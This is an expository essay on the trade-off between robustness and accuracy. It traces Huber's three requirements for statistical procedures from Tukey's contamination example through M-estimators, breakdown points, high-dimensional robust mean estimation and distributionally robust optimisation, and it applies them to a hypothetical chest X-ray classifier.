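# The trade-off between robustness and accuracy in machine learning, and Huber's three requirements for behaviour when design assumptions fail

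## What Huber asked of a statistical procedure, and what it means for a learned model

Robustness, in statistics and machine learning, is a procedure's ability to keep giving usable answers when its assumptions fail. Accuracy is how often, or how closely, the procedure is right. The two often conflict, which researchers call the trade-off between robustness and accuracy. A procedure tuned to one set of conditions tends to do best there and worse elsewhere, while one that copes with many conditions tends to be slightly less accurate in each. Statisticians met this trade-off long before modern machine learning, when they studied how to estimate a quantity from measurements that include some bad ones. Much of the vocabulary comes from the Swiss statistician Peter Huber.

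Huber's book *Robust Statistics* (1981; second edition with Elvezio Ronchetti, 2009) lists three features that any statistical procedure should have. The first is "optimal or nearly optimal" efficiency at the assumed model. A model is a mathematical description of how the data arise, for instance that measurement errors follow the normal, bell-shaped distribution. Efficiency is the smallest achievable variance divided by the estimator's variance when the model is true. The second is that small deviations from the assumptions "should impair the performance only slightly". For example, the variance of an estimate should stay close to the value calculated at the model. The third is that somewhat larger deviations "should not cause a catastrophe". Loh (2023), in *Robust statistics*, calls these requirements efficiency, stability and breakdown.

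Statistical theory before 1960 concentrated on the first requirement. Huber (2009), in *On the Non-Optimality of Optimal Procedures*, recalls that a young mathematical statistician of that time would not have dared to submit a new procedure to a good journal without proving it optimal in some sense. A small example about measuring spread changed this.

### Eddington, Fisher and Tukey

In 1914 the astronomer Arthur Eddington recommended measuring how widely observations scatter by the mean absolute deviation, which is their average distance from the mean. The usual alternative is the root-mean-square deviation, the square root of the average squared distance. The statistician Ronald Fisher objected in 1920, showing that for normal errors the root-mean-square deviation is, in Huber's phrasing, 12% more efficient. Hampel (1973), in *Robust Estimation*, states the same result as an efficiency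 of 88% for the mean absolute deviation. This means that the mean absolute deviation needs about 114 observations to match the precision that the root-mean-square deviation gets from 100.

Fisher's mathematics was correct. In 1960 the American statistician John Tukey asked what becomes of the comparison if a few of the observations are less precise than the rest. He supposed that errors follow the distribution

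F(x) = (1 − ε) Φ(x/σ) + ε Φ(x/3σ),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. Most errors have standard deviation σ, and a fraction ε have standard deviation 3σ. That fraction is the contamination, the share of the data that comes from some source other than the assumed one.

The effect on the two measures follows from how each treats a large error. Errors from the wider source are three times as large on average, so their squares are nine times as large and their fourth powers 81 times. The precision of the mean absolute deviation depends on the average size of the errors and of their squares. The precision of the root-mean-square deviation depends on the fourth powers as well. With 1% contamination the average absolute error rises by 2% and the average square by 8%, but the average fourth power rises by 80%. In large samples, after rescaling so that both measures estimate the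 same quantity, the efficiency of the mean absolute deviation relative to its rival is

[(3(1 + 80ε)/(1 + 8ε)² − 1)/4] ÷ [π(1 + 8ε)/(2(1 + 2ε)²) − 1].

The relative efficiency is 0.88 at ε = 0, which matches Fisher's figure. It rises to 1.44 at 1% contamination and about 2.0 at 5%, where the method Fisher rejected is about twice as efficient as the one he preferred.

The sources differ on where the ranking reverses. Stigler (2010) gives the figure from Tukey's article as 0.8%. Hampel gives 0.18% and credits Huber with the correction. Huber (2009) rounds this to 0.2% and adds that the mean absolute deviation ranks higher until ε reaches one half. The formula above agrees with the corrected figure. At that level, a sample of 1,000 observations contains about two from the wider source, and each has roughly a two-in-three chance of falling within 3σ of the centre, where it would not look unusual.

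Whether this matters in practice depends on how clean real data are. Huber puts the usual rate of gross errors between 1% and 10%. Hampel collected some of the evidence, including a spot check of a clinic's medical records that found 8–12% gross errors and a study of seismogram readings that found 5% certain errors and another 2% suspected. One statistician who worked with industrial data had seen a set of about 3,000 points in which he could find nothing wrong, and he considered it exceptional. These are only a handful of reports, some informal and all from before 1973, but the threshold is so low that the true rates could be a fifth of those reported and still exceed it. Careful observations can also depart from the normal distribution. The physicist and statistician Harold Jeffreys analysed nine long series of them and found somewhat longer tails than the normal distribution allows. Hampel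 calculates that for errors of that shape, the efficiency of the standard deviation is between 40% and 83%, while the unsuspecting user believes it to be 100%.

Other scientists besides Eddington had noticed such things in practice, but Huber (2002), in *John W. Tukey's Contributions to Robust Statistics*, credits Tukey with seeing the general problem, which was that some standard procedures are extremely sensitive to seemingly negligible departures from their assumptions. Gross departures get noticed, so the practical concern, Tukey wrote, was with "indetectable or barely detectable non-normality".

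### Robustness as insurance

Huber drew a general lesson from the example: procedures that are optimal at a model are "unstable under small deviations from the ideal situation". He offered this as a rule of experience, backed by worked cases, rather than a theorem about every optimal procedure. Another of his cases, which doesn't involve outliers, concerns an experimenter who wants to fit a straight line and can choose where to take the measurements. If the true relationship is exactly linear, the best plan is to take every measurement at the two ends of the range. If it bends slightly, spacing the measurements evenly can do better. Huber found that the curvature can be too slight for a statistical test to detect yet large enough for even spacing to beat the ends-only plan. Even spacing also provides measurements in the middle, which the experimenter can use to check whether the relationship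 is linear.

With n observations, standard tests of whether data fit a model can only just detect deviations of the order of 1/√n. An analyst can find larger deviations and deal with them by inspecting the data or changing the model. Smaller ones go undetected, and Huber argues that robustness should cover these "in the insurance sense". A robust procedure loses some efficiency when the model is exactly right. In the dispute over spread, a user of Eddington's measure loses Fisher's 12% if there is no contamination, but gains far more than that at contamination rates Huber considers ordinary.

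Huber gave the most weight to the second requirement, stability under small departures from the model, which he called the "basic, overriding requirement". During the 1970s, under Tukey's influence, many statisticians began using "robustness" to mean good performance across the widest possible range of error distributions, a change Huber resisted. The third requirement is usually measured by the breakdown point, the smallest fraction of bad data that can push an estimate arbitrarily far from the truth. Huber thought that insisting uncritically on a very high breakdown point was just as foolish as uncritically using a procedure with a very low one.

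### The three requirements for a classifier of medical scans

A learned model also has design assumptions about its data and conditions of use, though its developers may never have written them down. An imaginary classifier, for example, labels chest X-rays as showing pneumonia or not. Its developers trained it on images from one hospital, and a second hospital with a different scanner now wants to use it. Nobody stated the assumption that all images come from the first hospital's scanner, but the training data contained no others.

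Kowald, Scher and colleagues (2024) apply Huber's three requirements to learned models in *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI*, a survey of what people require of AI systems. They treat the first requirement as accuracy and the other two as robustness.

For the X-ray classifier, the first requirement concerns new patients at the original hospital. The relevant measure is clean accuracy, the share of correct answers on unaltered test inputs from the same source as the training data. If the classifier labels 940 of 1,000 such scans correctly, its clean accuracy is 94%. The analogy with statistics is loose even here. Fisher could calculate the smallest variance that any estimator could achieve under normal errors, but nobody can calculate the best accuracy attainable on chest X-rays, so in practice "nearly optimal" means close to the best rival model.

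The second requirement concerns small changes, and machine-learning researchers study two main kinds. A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. The second hospital's scanner may produce slightly darker or grainier images, and the classifier should then lose only a little accuracy. Ordinary accuracy on that hospital's scans is enough to measure this loss. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input that someone designs to make the model err, such as a pattern added to a scan but too faint for a radiologist to notice. Measuring its effect requires robust accuracy, which is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly after the worst change that a stated attack finds within a stated limit.

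*Engineering Trustworthy AI* (2024) defines the idea formally. Each input x has a region of permitted alterations around it, and the classifier is counted wrong on x if it mislabels any point x′ in that region. Since the region normally includes the unaltered scan, robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy. If the classifier still labels 600 of the 1,000 scans correctly under an attack that may change each pixel's brightness by at most 1%, robust accuracy is 60% for that attack and that limit. A better attack might find errors that this one missed, so the measured figure can overstate the model's robust accuracy on those scans but cannot understate it.

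A classifier that fell from 94% to 60% in this way would fail the second requirement for such attacks. It might still do well on the second hospital's scans, because the changes a new scanner makes to the images are not chosen to make the model fail. Kowald and colleagues list robustness to shift, to noise and to attack as separate properties and conclude that no single notion covers them all. Anyone who claims that a model is robust therefore needs to say which kind of change it is robust to.

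Huber's insurance argument carries over fairly well. If the second hospital checks the classifier on 1,000 of its own scans, chance alone gives the measured accuracy a margin of about 1.5 percentage points either way. A fall from 94% to 93% would be within that margin, and the hospital would go on using the model without knowing. His division of labour, in which an analyst catches the large deviations, carries over less well. In 1973 Hampel warned of the danger that computers would process more and more data without a competent statistician looking at it. A classifier that reads scans automatically processes data this way every day, so it depends on the third requirement more than Huber had in mind.

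Kowald and colleagues also say that high accuracy and high robustness are rarely possible together. They give the example of a face detector that does very well with one camera, one angle and one kind of lighting but may fail when any of these changes. A second detector is slightly less accurate but works about equally well with different cameras and lighting. The example is plausible and resembles the dispute between Eddington and Fisher. But it isn't based on measurements, and it doesn't show how much accuracy must be lost or whether a better method could avoid the loss.

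### What counts as a catastrophe

Suppose someone feeds the X-ray classifier a picture of a knee, or an image with black and white reversed. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalogue for assessing AI applications, separates such inputs from noise, distortion and adversarial examples. It requires developers to specify the boundary within which the application should still give correct results, and it places noise, distortion and adversarial examples inside that boundary. Inputs that nobody could expect the application to process meaningfully come under a separate heading, on intercepting errors. This distinction corresponds roughly to the one between Huber's second and third requirements. For inputs of the second kind, the best response may be to decline to answer, since no answer about pneumonia is right for a picture of a knee.

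The catastrophe Huber had in mind was numerical, with bad data moving an estimate far from the truth. Ronchetti (2020), in *The main contributions of robust statistics to statistical science*, describes the breakdown point as the contamination a procedure can tolerate before it becomes "arbitrarily biased". A single mistyped reading, if large enough, can move an average any distance from the truth. The error of a classifier with two possible labels is limited, because every wrong label counts the same and accuracy cannot fall below zero.

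Later writers interpreted "catastrophe" as harm, though Huber's list concerns statistical procedures and does not mention danger. Kowald and colleagues attribute to Huber a version in which a model far from its intended setting should "not trigger nonsensical or dangerous outputs". Liu's *Harnessing Robust Statistics for Trustworthy AI*, which applies robust statistics to language models and other neural networks, likewise describes catastrophic failures that bring economic, ethical and societal risks.

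Extending the third requirement from large numerical errors to harmful ones is reasonable, but the two are not always the same. An estimate a thousand times too high may do no damage, because anyone can see that it is absurd. A missed pneumonia can kill a patient, and the classifier will miss some even on ordinary scans at the original hospital, where every design assumption holds. Those misses do not breach the third requirement, which applies only when conditions have moved well away from the assumed ones. Accuracy figures alone cannot show whether a model meets the requirement in its newer sense, because the harm depends on how the hospital uses the label. If a radiologist reads every scan anyway, a wrong "healthy" may waste only a few minutes, but a patient may die if the label alone decides who goes home.

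## Mathematical results on estimating an average from contaminated data

The three requirements are easiest to study in the simple problem of estimating the centre of a set of measurements when a few of them are bad. Mathematicians have solved much of this problem exactly, so a statistician can quantify each requirement and calculate how much of one to give up for another.

### Huber's problem and its solution

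Tukey had shown how badly a standard estimator can do under slight contamination, and he and others had tried out substitutes for the mean, such as averages that leave out the extreme readings. In 1964 Huber asked which estimator would be best. He supposed that measurements scatter around an unknown value with errors from the distribution

F = (1 − ε)Φ + εH,

where Φ is the normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and H is any distribution symmetric about zero. The statistician knows ε but not H. Huber kept his predecessors' criterion, the variance of the estimate, and looked for the estimator whose variance is smallest under the most damaging H. Statisticians call such an estimator minimax. The variances below are asymptotic, meaning the variance of the estimate multiplied by the number of observations n, when n is large. For the mean of clean data this figure is 1.

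The mean is the value T at which the deviations x − T add up to zero, so a reading counts in proportion to its distance from T. The median is the value at which the signs of the deviations add up to zero, so every reading counts equally, however far away it is. Huber considered the whole family of estimators that solve

Σ ψ(x − T) = 0

for some function ψ, which he called M-estimators. When the errors are symmetric, their asymptotic variance is

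V(ψ, F) = E[ψ(x)²] / (E[ψ′(x)])²,

where E is the average over F and ψ′ is the slope of ψ. For the mean, ψ(x) = x and the variance is 1 − ε plus ε times the variance of H. Since H may be as wide as it likes, the mean has no worst-case limit at all.

To find the best ψ, Huber looked for the hardest error distribution. If the statistician knew the density f of the errors, the best choice would be the maximum likelihood estimator, which has ψ = −f′/f. The hardest density is therefore the one for which even this tailor-made estimator has the largest variance. It turns out to be

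f₀(x) = (1 − ε)φ(x) for |x| ≤ k,
f₀(x) = (1 − ε)φ(k)e^(−k(|x| − k)) for |x| > k,

where φ is the normal density. The middle is normal and the tails fall off exponentially. Huber had expected much heavier tails. Taking −f₀′/f₀ gives x in the middle and ±k in the tails, so the best ψ treats small deviations as the mean does and clips large ones at ±k.

The value of k follows from the fact that a density must have total area 1. The middle has area (1 − ε)(2Φ(k) − 1) and the two tails together have area (1 − ε)·2φ(k)/k. Setting the sum to 1 and rearranging gives

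2φ(k)/k − 2Φ(−k) = ε/(1 − ε).

It remains to check that f₀ really is the worst case for the clipped ψ. Contamination can add at most εk² to the numerator of V, because ψ² never exceeds k². It cannot reduce the average slope below (1 − ε)(2Φ(k) − 1), because ψ never slopes downward. Both limits are reached together when all the contamination lies beyond ±k, as it does in f₀. No rival estimator can guarantee a lower variance, because against f₀ the clipped rule is already the best there is. Substituting the equation for k into V simplifies the worst-case variance to

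1 / [(1 − ε)(2Φ(k) − 1)].

*Robust Statistics* extends the theorem from the normal distribution to any symmetric distribution whose log-density is concave and smooth enough.

### A worked example at 5% contamination

For ε = 5%, the right-hand side of the equation for k is 0.0526. At k = 1.40 the left-hand side is 0.2139 − 0.1615 = 0.0524, which is slightly too small. The solution is k ≈ 1.398, which gives 2Φ(k) − 1 = 0.838 and a worst-case variance of 1/(0.95 × 0.838) = 1.26. On clean data the average of ψ² is 0.735, and the variance is 0.735/0.838² = 1.05. The table compares this estimator with the mean and the median.

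| Estimator | Clean data | 5% of errors have standard deviation 10 | Worst symmetric contamination of 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.00 | 5.95 | no limit |
| Median | 1.57 | 1.72 | 1.74 |
| Huber's estimator, k = 1.40 | 1.05 | 1.23 | 1.26 |

On clean data, Huber's estimator requires about 105 observations to match the precision of the mean with 100. Under the contamination in the third column, the mean requires nearly five times as many observations as Huber's estimator. The median also withstands contamination, but it requires far more observations than Huber's estimator when the data are clean.

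The variance on clean data rises with the fraction of contamination, ε, that the statistician wants to guard against. For 1%, k is 1.95, and the variance is 1.01 on clean data and at most 1.07 with contamination. For 10%, k is 1.14, and these variances are 1.08 and 1.49. Nobody knows the true ε in practice, but a wrong guess does little harm here. A statistician who prepares for 5% and meets 10% has a worst-case variance of 1.51 instead of 1.49.

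Suppose a surveyor takes ten readings with a standard deviation of about 1: 8.6, 9.0, 9.3, 9.7, 9.9, 10.1, 10.4, 10.7, 11.0 and 11.3. Their mean and median are both 10.0. If the surveyor mistypes 11.0 as 110, the mean rises to 19.9 but the median stays at 10.0. Huber's equation with k = 1.4 clips the deviations of 8.6 and 110 from the estimate to −1.4 and +1.4, which cancel. The estimate is therefore the average of the other eight readings, 10.05, and would be the same if the mistyped value were even larger.

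A common rule for deleting bad readings discards anything more than three standard deviations from the mean, but it would miss the surveyor's error. The mistyped reading of 110 raises the sample's standard deviation to 31.7, so it is only 2.85 standard deviations from the mean, which is the furthest any reading in a sample of ten can be. *Robust estimators*, a textbook chapter, warns that the usual estimates can hide outliers in this way. It describes a safer measure of spread, the median absolute deviation, which is 1.48 times the readings' median distance from their median. For the surveyor's readings this is 1.04 with or without the error, and 110 is about 96 such units from the centre. Huber's estimator also needs a measure of this kind, because k is expressed in standard deviations and the user rarely knows the true standard deviation.

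### A measure for each requirement

Efficiency measures how well an estimator meets the first requirement. On clean normal data, Huber's estimator with k = 1.40 has an efficiency of 96% and the median has 64%. The 10% trimmed mean, which drops the lowest and highest tenth of the readings and averages the rest, has about 94%.

For the second requirement, the worst-case variance is one measure. Another is the influence function, introduced by Hampel, which describes what a tiny amount of contamination at a single point x does to an estimate:

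IF(x) = lim [T((1 − t)F + tΔₓ) − T(F)] / t as t → 0.

Here T(F) is the value that the estimator approaches with unlimited data from F, and Δₓ is the distribution with all its probability at x. In a sample of n readings, one extra reading at x moves the estimate by roughly IF(x)/n. For the mean, the influence is x minus the true centre, which has no limit. For an M-estimator, it is ψ(x) divided by the average slope of ψ, so clipping ψ limits the influence. With k = 1.40, the influence rises to 1.67 and stays there. The surveyor's typing error moved one reading from 1.0 above the centre to beyond the clipping point. The influence function predicts a shift of (1.4 − 1.0)/(0.838 × 10), or 0.048, and the actual shift was 0.05.

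The largest value of the influence function is called the gross-error sensitivity, γ. Lecture notes from the University of British Columbia's *Optimally Bounding the GES (Hampel's Problem)* (2015) prove that, for any M-estimator whose ψ never decreases,

worst-case variance = (clean variance)/(1 − ε) + εγ²/(1 − ε)².

In the 5% example the two terms are 1.10 and 0.15. The formula combines the first two requirements in one sum, so a smaller γ trades off against a larger clean variance. The median has the smallest possible sensitivity, √(π/2) or about 1.25, but its clean variance of 1.57 outweighs this benefit.

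Hampel instead fixed an upper limit on γ, looked for the smallest clean variance, and arrived at the same clipped estimators. The University of British Columbia notes describe Hampel's version as the one with real statistical meaning and Huber's as "just a nice mathematical elaboration". Huber takes nearly the opposite view, arguing that the influence function describes only the limit as contamination goes to zero, and that some estimators with a bounded influence function at the model are still unstable close to it. Both methods give the same estimator for the centre of a normal distribution. The choice between them matters in more complicated problems, where Hampel's method still gives an answer but Huber's exact theory does not. For those problems, Huber advises checking at least the breakdown point.

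A third measure for the second requirement is the maximum bias, the furthest that a fraction ε of bad data can move the estimate when n is unlimited. For the median it is Φ⁻¹(1/(2(1 − ε))), which is 0.066 standard deviations at 5% contamination, compared with 0.088 for Huber's estimator. *Robust Statistics* proves that the median's maximum bias is the smallest possible for any estimator that shifts by a constant when every reading shifts by that constant.

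Multiplying ε by γ gives an estimate of the maximum bias. According to a rule of thumb quoted in the same lectures, this estimate is quite accurate for contamination up to a quarter of the breakdown point. The rule roughly holds for the median. At 12.5% contamination, a quarter of the median's breakdown point, the estimate is 0.16 and the true maximum bias is 0.18, but at 40% the estimate is 0.50 and the true value is 0.97.

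For the third requirement, the breakdown point is zero for the mean and 10% for the 10% trimmed mean. It approaches one half for the median and for Huber's estimator with known scale. If Huber's estimate were far from the good readings, each of them would pull it back with the full weight k, and a minority of bad readings, each also limited to k, could not balance them. A high breakdown point only rules out unlimited error. At 40% contamination, which is below its breakdown point, the median can still be wrong by almost one standard deviation.

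### When the bad readings lie on one side

Huber's theorem covers only symmetric contamination, but real errors are often lopsided. For example, a sensor that sticks at its maximum always errs upwards. Huber calls the assumption of exact symmetry "repugnant" because it violates the spirit of robustness.

He made the assumption because one-sided contamination causes a bias that doesn't shrink as data accumulate, whereas random error falls in proportion to 1/√n. In the limit only the bias matters, so the median would always be the best choice under the theory, despite its low efficiency. Huber replied that at the sample sizes and contamination rates of practical interest, random error is usually larger than the bias. The formulas above give a rough check. If 5% of the readings lie far out on one side, Huber's estimator has a smaller total error than the median up to about 140 observations,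 and a larger one beyond that. At 1% contamination, with k chosen to match, the switch happens at about 2,000 observations. Huber's reply was therefore reasonable for the datasets of 1964, but with millions of observations the bias is the larger error.

Huber's more complete answer came in 1968 and drops both the symmetry and the reliance on large samples. The large-sample theory had a second weakness, which he considered more serious: 1% contamination means something quite different in a sample of 10 than in a sample of 1,000. In the new version the user chooses a margin a, and the aim is to make the probability α as small as possible while guaranteeing

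P(T < θ − a) ≤ α and P(T > θ + a) ≤ α

for every true value θ and every contaminating distribution, symmetric or not. The solution is again an M-estimator with ψ clipped at ±k. Here k depends on ε and a but not on n. Huber regretted that this result attracted much less notice than the others, and suspected that its unusual kind of interval didn't fit how statisticians were used to thinking.

Others kept the large-sample approach and counted bias as part of the error. In *Robust Estimates of Location*, Jaeckel (1971) let the one-sided contamination shrink as the sample grows, so that bias and random error stay comparable, and proved a minimax result for the two combined. In *Optimal Robust M-Estimates of Location*, Fraiman, Yohai and Zamar (2001) allowed every kind of contamination at a fixed rate and minimised measures that combine variance and bias.

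Recent work usually assumes a more hostile setting, in which an adversary inspects the sample and then replaces any fraction ε of the readings. This covers deliberately planted training data as well as accidents. The unavoidable error depends on what the statistician assumes about the good data. It is of order ε if they are normal, but of order √ε, which is much larger when ε is small, if they are only known to have a finite variance. Diakonikolas and Kane (2019) explain the difference in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*. A distribution with variance 1 can have 1% of its values about ten standard deviations above the rest, which raises its mean by about 0.1. No estimator can distinguish these values from ones planted by an adversary.

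No single estimator is best under all of these assumptions. de Juan and Mazuelas (2025), in *On the Optimality of the Median-of-Means Estimator under Adversarial Contamination*, studied median-of-means, which splits the data into blocks, averages each block and takes the median of the averages. They proved that its error has the best possible order when the good data have finite variance, and also for a class of symmetric distributions that includes the normal. When the good data have light tails but may be asymmetric, its error is of order ε^(2/3), while the trimmed mean achieves ε√log(1/ε). At 1% contamination these are 0.046 and 0.021, ignoring constant factors. Median-of-means does better on normal data, where it reaches order ε and the trimmed mean does not.

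Oliveira, Orenstein and Rico (2025), in *Finite-sample properties of the trimmed mean*, proved that a trimmed mean is optimal up to a constant factor over a wide range of heavy-tailed distributions. The user needs to know the contamination rate, but not how heavy the tails are. With 1,000 readings, 5% contamination and 99% confidence, their rule discards the 56 lowest and 56 highest readings.

### High breakdown in regression

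For a simple average, the second and third requirements are compatible, and the median does well on both. They can diverge in regression, where the statistician fits a line or plane to data. A single bad point is enough to make ordinary least squares break down, and it does the same to the regression version of the median if it lies at an extreme position, where it has great leverage over the slope.

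Least median of squares, which Hampel and the Belgian statistician Peter Rousseeuw developed, was designed to withstand contaminated data. It chooses the line with the smallest median squared residual, where a residual is the vertical distance from a point to the line. With n points in general position and p coefficients to estimate, its breakdown point is (⌊n/2⌋ − p + 2)/n. This approaches one half as n grows, so nearly half the data can be arbitrarily wrong without moving the fit arbitrarily far.

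Huber objects that least median of squares sacrifices too much for its robustness. Its error falls at the rate n^(−1/3) instead of the usual n^(−1/2), so making the estimate ten times as precise takes 1,000 times as much data instead of 100 times. The method therefore fails the first requirement badly. Its computing time also grows exponentially with p. Later methods called S-estimates restored the usual rate, but they give a unique answer that changes smoothly with the data only under certain conditions. Huber cites the statistician Laurie Davies, who observed that all known high-breakdown regression estimators are inherently unstable, which violates the second requirement.

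One of his examples shows the source of the instability. An experimenter measures a response at the p + 1 corners of a simplex (a triangle when p = 2, a tetrahedron when p = 3), with m readings at each corner. Every method has a breakdown point of at most about 1/(2(p + 1)), because corrupting half the readings at one corner is enough to corrupt the value there. With p = 4 and 20 readings per corner, 10 bad readings out of 100 are enough.

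If the experimenter now shifts the measuring positions by minute amounts, so that no two coincide, the formal breakdown point of least median of squares rises to nearly one half, although nothing of substance has changed. The fit can then withstand gross errors in nearly half the readings because it relies less on the 20 readings at a corner than on a value extrapolated from the 80 readings at the other four. But extrapolating from such tightly clustered points magnifies small errors, so even rounding errors can spoil the fit if they affect most of the data.

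Huber therefore asks for a compromise. *Robust Statistics* describes one family of such methods, MM-estimators, which first obtain a rough fit and a robust measure of spread, then refine the fit with a bounded or clipped penalty. Huber also doubts that large samples need a very high breakdown point. When a third of a large dataset is bad, there may be enough bad data to model separately, and the analyst may learn more from doing so than from using a method that only tolerates the bad data.

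### Many dimensions

For normal data in one dimension, the median's error is within a constant factor of the best possible. Modern datasets often record thousands of quantities for each item, and the obvious extension of the median does badly there. Suppose each item has d independent measurements, all normal with standard deviation 1, and we want to estimate all d averages. The error is the straight-line distance between the vector of estimates and the vector of true averages.

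The coordinate-wise median takes the median of each measurement separately. If 5% of the items lie far out in the positive direction on every measurement, each median is off by 0.066. The total error across d measurements is the square root of the sum of the squared errors, or 0.066√d, which is 0.66 for 100 measurements and 6.6 for 10,000. Collecting more items doesn't reduce this error.

Another extension, the Tukey median, avoids the growth with d. It picks the point that lies deepest in the data, meaning that even the most uneven flat cut through it leaves as many items as possible on the smaller side. Because it accounts for every direction at once, its error is of order √(d/n) + ε. The first term is the ordinary error of the mean on clean data, and the second does not depend on d. But finding the Tukey median is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in high dimensions. Kamath (2025), in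 *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics*, notes that every method before 2016 had either a running time that grew exponentially with the dimension or an error that grew with it. Kamath quotes Huber's 1997 complaint that the regression methods then available could not handle even a medium-sized problem, with 2,000 rows and 50 columns.

Removing outliers one by one doesn't solve the problem either. With 10,000 measurements per item, nearly every good item lies between 97 and 103 units from the centre, since the small deviations in all the coordinates add up. An adversary can place 5% of the items exactly 100 units from the centre, all in the same direction. Their distances are ordinary, yet together they move the mean by 5 units. Diakonikolas and Kane point out that it isn't necessary to find every outlier. Bad items scattered in random directions largely cancel out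 and have little effect on the mean. Only a "conspiracy" of outliers in roughly the same direction can move it far, and such a group detectably raises the variance in that direction. In the example, the variance is about 476 instead of 1.

Filtering algorithms look for this trace. Two groups found the first efficient methods of this general kind in 2016: Diakonikolas, Kamath and four colleagues, and Lai, Rao and Vempala. A typical filter works as follows:

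1. Compute the mean of the data and the direction in which the data vary most.
2. If the variance in that direction is close to what clean data would have, return the mean.
3. Otherwise, project every item onto that direction and find a distance beyond which there are far more items than a normal distribution allows.
4. Delete the items beyond that distance and start again.

Each round may delete some good items, but it deletes more bad ones. The procedure can stop safely because, by a lemma, the mean is within order δ + √(ελ) of the truth if the good data are well behaved and no direction has a variance above 1 + λ. For normal data, δ is of order ε√log(1/ε). The final error is of order √(d/n) + ε√log(1/ε). At 5% contamination the second term is about 0.09 before constant factors, whether there are ten measurements or 10,000. There is evidence that no fast algorithm can remove the extra logarithmic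 factor.

On clean data with a large enough sample, the filter usually passes the data at the first check and returns the ordinary mean, so it loses almost nothing on the first requirement. However, the algorithm must be given the expected variance of the good data, or at least an upper limit on it. With only an upper limit, the contamination term rises to order √ε. These guarantees also do not specify constant factors, whereas Huber's theorem gives exact figures.

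The method also needs a great deal of data. *Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study* (2025) points out that the theory assumes a sample size of order d/ε², which is about four million items for 10,000 measurements per item and 5% contamination. The study tests how robust methods perform on smaller samples, where the ordinary sampling error of the good data alone is larger than ε.

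*The optimization landscape of robust high-dimensional mean estimation* (2026) shows that one trade-off between accuracy and computing time remains. A multivariate version of the trimmed mean achieves the best possible error even for heavy-tailed data, but nobody knows how to compute it in polynomial time. Simple schemes that give suspicious data points less weight are fast and accurate, even though they solve a non-convex problem, where an algorithm can normally get stuck at a poor solution.

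Under Huber's model, the error never falls to zero, however much data is collected, because an adversary can make one normal distribution look like another with a slightly different centre. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of open problems, calls the model "quite pessimistic" for this reason. It says that natural limits on the contamination lead to better guarantees, but that little is known about them in high dimensions.

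Two papers study restricted forms of contamination. *Efficient Multivariate Robust Mean Estimation Under Mean-Shift Contamination* (2025) assumes that bad items have the same random noise as good ones and differ only in where they are centred. Under that restriction the error goes to zero as data accumulate, and the paper gives the first polynomial-time algorithm to achieve this. *High-dimensional estimation with missing data* (2026) treats a milder form of contamination that arises when values are missing, and gives a fast algorithm whose error is close to the best possible. These guarantees depend on the restrictions holding, which is itself a design assumption, and they are lost against an unrestricted adversary.

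A user also needs to know how far off an estimate may be, but there is less theory to help with that. *Adaptive Robust Confidence Sets in High Dimensions* (2026) describes itself as the first systematic study of regions that adapt their size to the problem and are guaranteed to contain the true value when high-dimensional data is contaminated.

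## Conceptual analysis: how faulty training data differs from changed conditions of use

Huber's theorems and the later filtering algorithms protect an estimate against bad readings in the data that produced it. The X-ray classifier's training scans from the first hospital may be faultless, but it runs into trouble when the second hospital's scanner produces images unlike them. Robust estimation doesn't help with this. If a quantity averages 10 at the first site and 12 at the second, the median of the first site's readings stays close to 10 even when someone mistypes a few of them, so it is off by about 2 at the second site.

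### Errors before and after the decision

Blanchet, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics*, place contamination and distribution shift in a single cycle. An analyst collects a sample, fits a model to it, makes a decision based on the model and then applies it. Contamination occurs before the decision, while people or instruments are recording the data, and distribution shift occurs after the decision.

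How cautious the analyst should be depends partly on whether the analyst or an imagined adversary acts first. With contaminated data, the adversary acts first, without knowing which model the analyst will choose. The analyst then sees the contaminated data and can try to repair it, for instance by looking for a plausible clean version and fitting the model to that. With changed conditions of use, the analyst chooses the model first and the adversary responds to it. Blanchet and colleagues therefore describe robust statistics as optimistic and protection against changed conditions as pessimistic, and call them "fundamentally different philosophies".

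Huber's minimax theorem considers the worst way the sample could be corrupted, and the aim is still to recover the centre of the clean distribution. When the conditions of use shift, the clean training distribution is no longer the right target. The two problems can be confused because both involve a worst case.

Bad data also do less damage once a classifier has been trained than they do during training. One extreme value can badly distort an average, but a trained classifier labels each scan separately, so a bad scan affects only its own label. If 5% of the second hospital's scans were unusable and the rest resembled the first hospital's, an accuracy of 94% could fall to 89.3% at worst. A small change to every scan is more dangerous, and Huber's contamination formula does not describe it.

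### Distributionally robust optimisation

Distributionally robust optimisation is a general method for preparing a model for shift. The analyst chooses the model that minimises the worst expected loss over all distributions within a stated distance of the training data:

min over θ of [ max over Q with D(Q, P̂) ≤ ρ of E_Q ℓ(θ, z) ].

Here θ stands for the model's adjustable numbers, and the loss ℓ(θ, z) measures how badly the model does on example z. P̂ is the training data, D measures the distance between two distributions, and ρ is the largest distance the analyst wants to cover. Setting ρ to zero gives ordinary training.

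*Distributionally Robust Optimization*, a survey by Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), traces the approach to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied how many papers a newsvendor should order when only the mean and variance of demand are known. The survey credits the term "distributional robustness" to Huber. He used it for methods that cope with outliers, but it now also covers methods that do nearly the opposite.

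Two kinds of distance are common. A φ-divergence lets the adversary change how much each training example counts, but not add new ones. It can represent a hospital with more elderly patients, if the training data include some, but not a scanner that makes every image darker. An optimal-transport distance, such as the Wasserstein distance, lets the adversary move the examples themselves and penalises the average distance they move. It is closely related to adversarial training, which alters each training input to make it harder for the model.

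### The same records under both methods

Suppose a clinic wants to set one standard length for its appointments. In its ten records, eight appointments took 10 minutes and two took 20. The loss is the squared difference between the standard length and the time the patient needed.

An analyst who distrusts extreme records can drop the 20% with the highest loss. This leaves the eight short appointments and gives a slot of 10 minutes, compared with 12 for the average of all the records. An analyst who fears a shift in conditions can instead minimise the average loss over the worst half of the records. This is a form of distributionally robust optimisation in which no record may count for more than double its usual weight. The worst half consists of both long appointments and three of the short ones, and their average gives a slot of 14 minutes.

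| Method | Weight of each long record | Slot (minutes) | Loss if both long records are errors | Loss if 20% of appointments are long | Loss if 40% are long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trimming | 0% | 10 | 0 | 20 | 40 |
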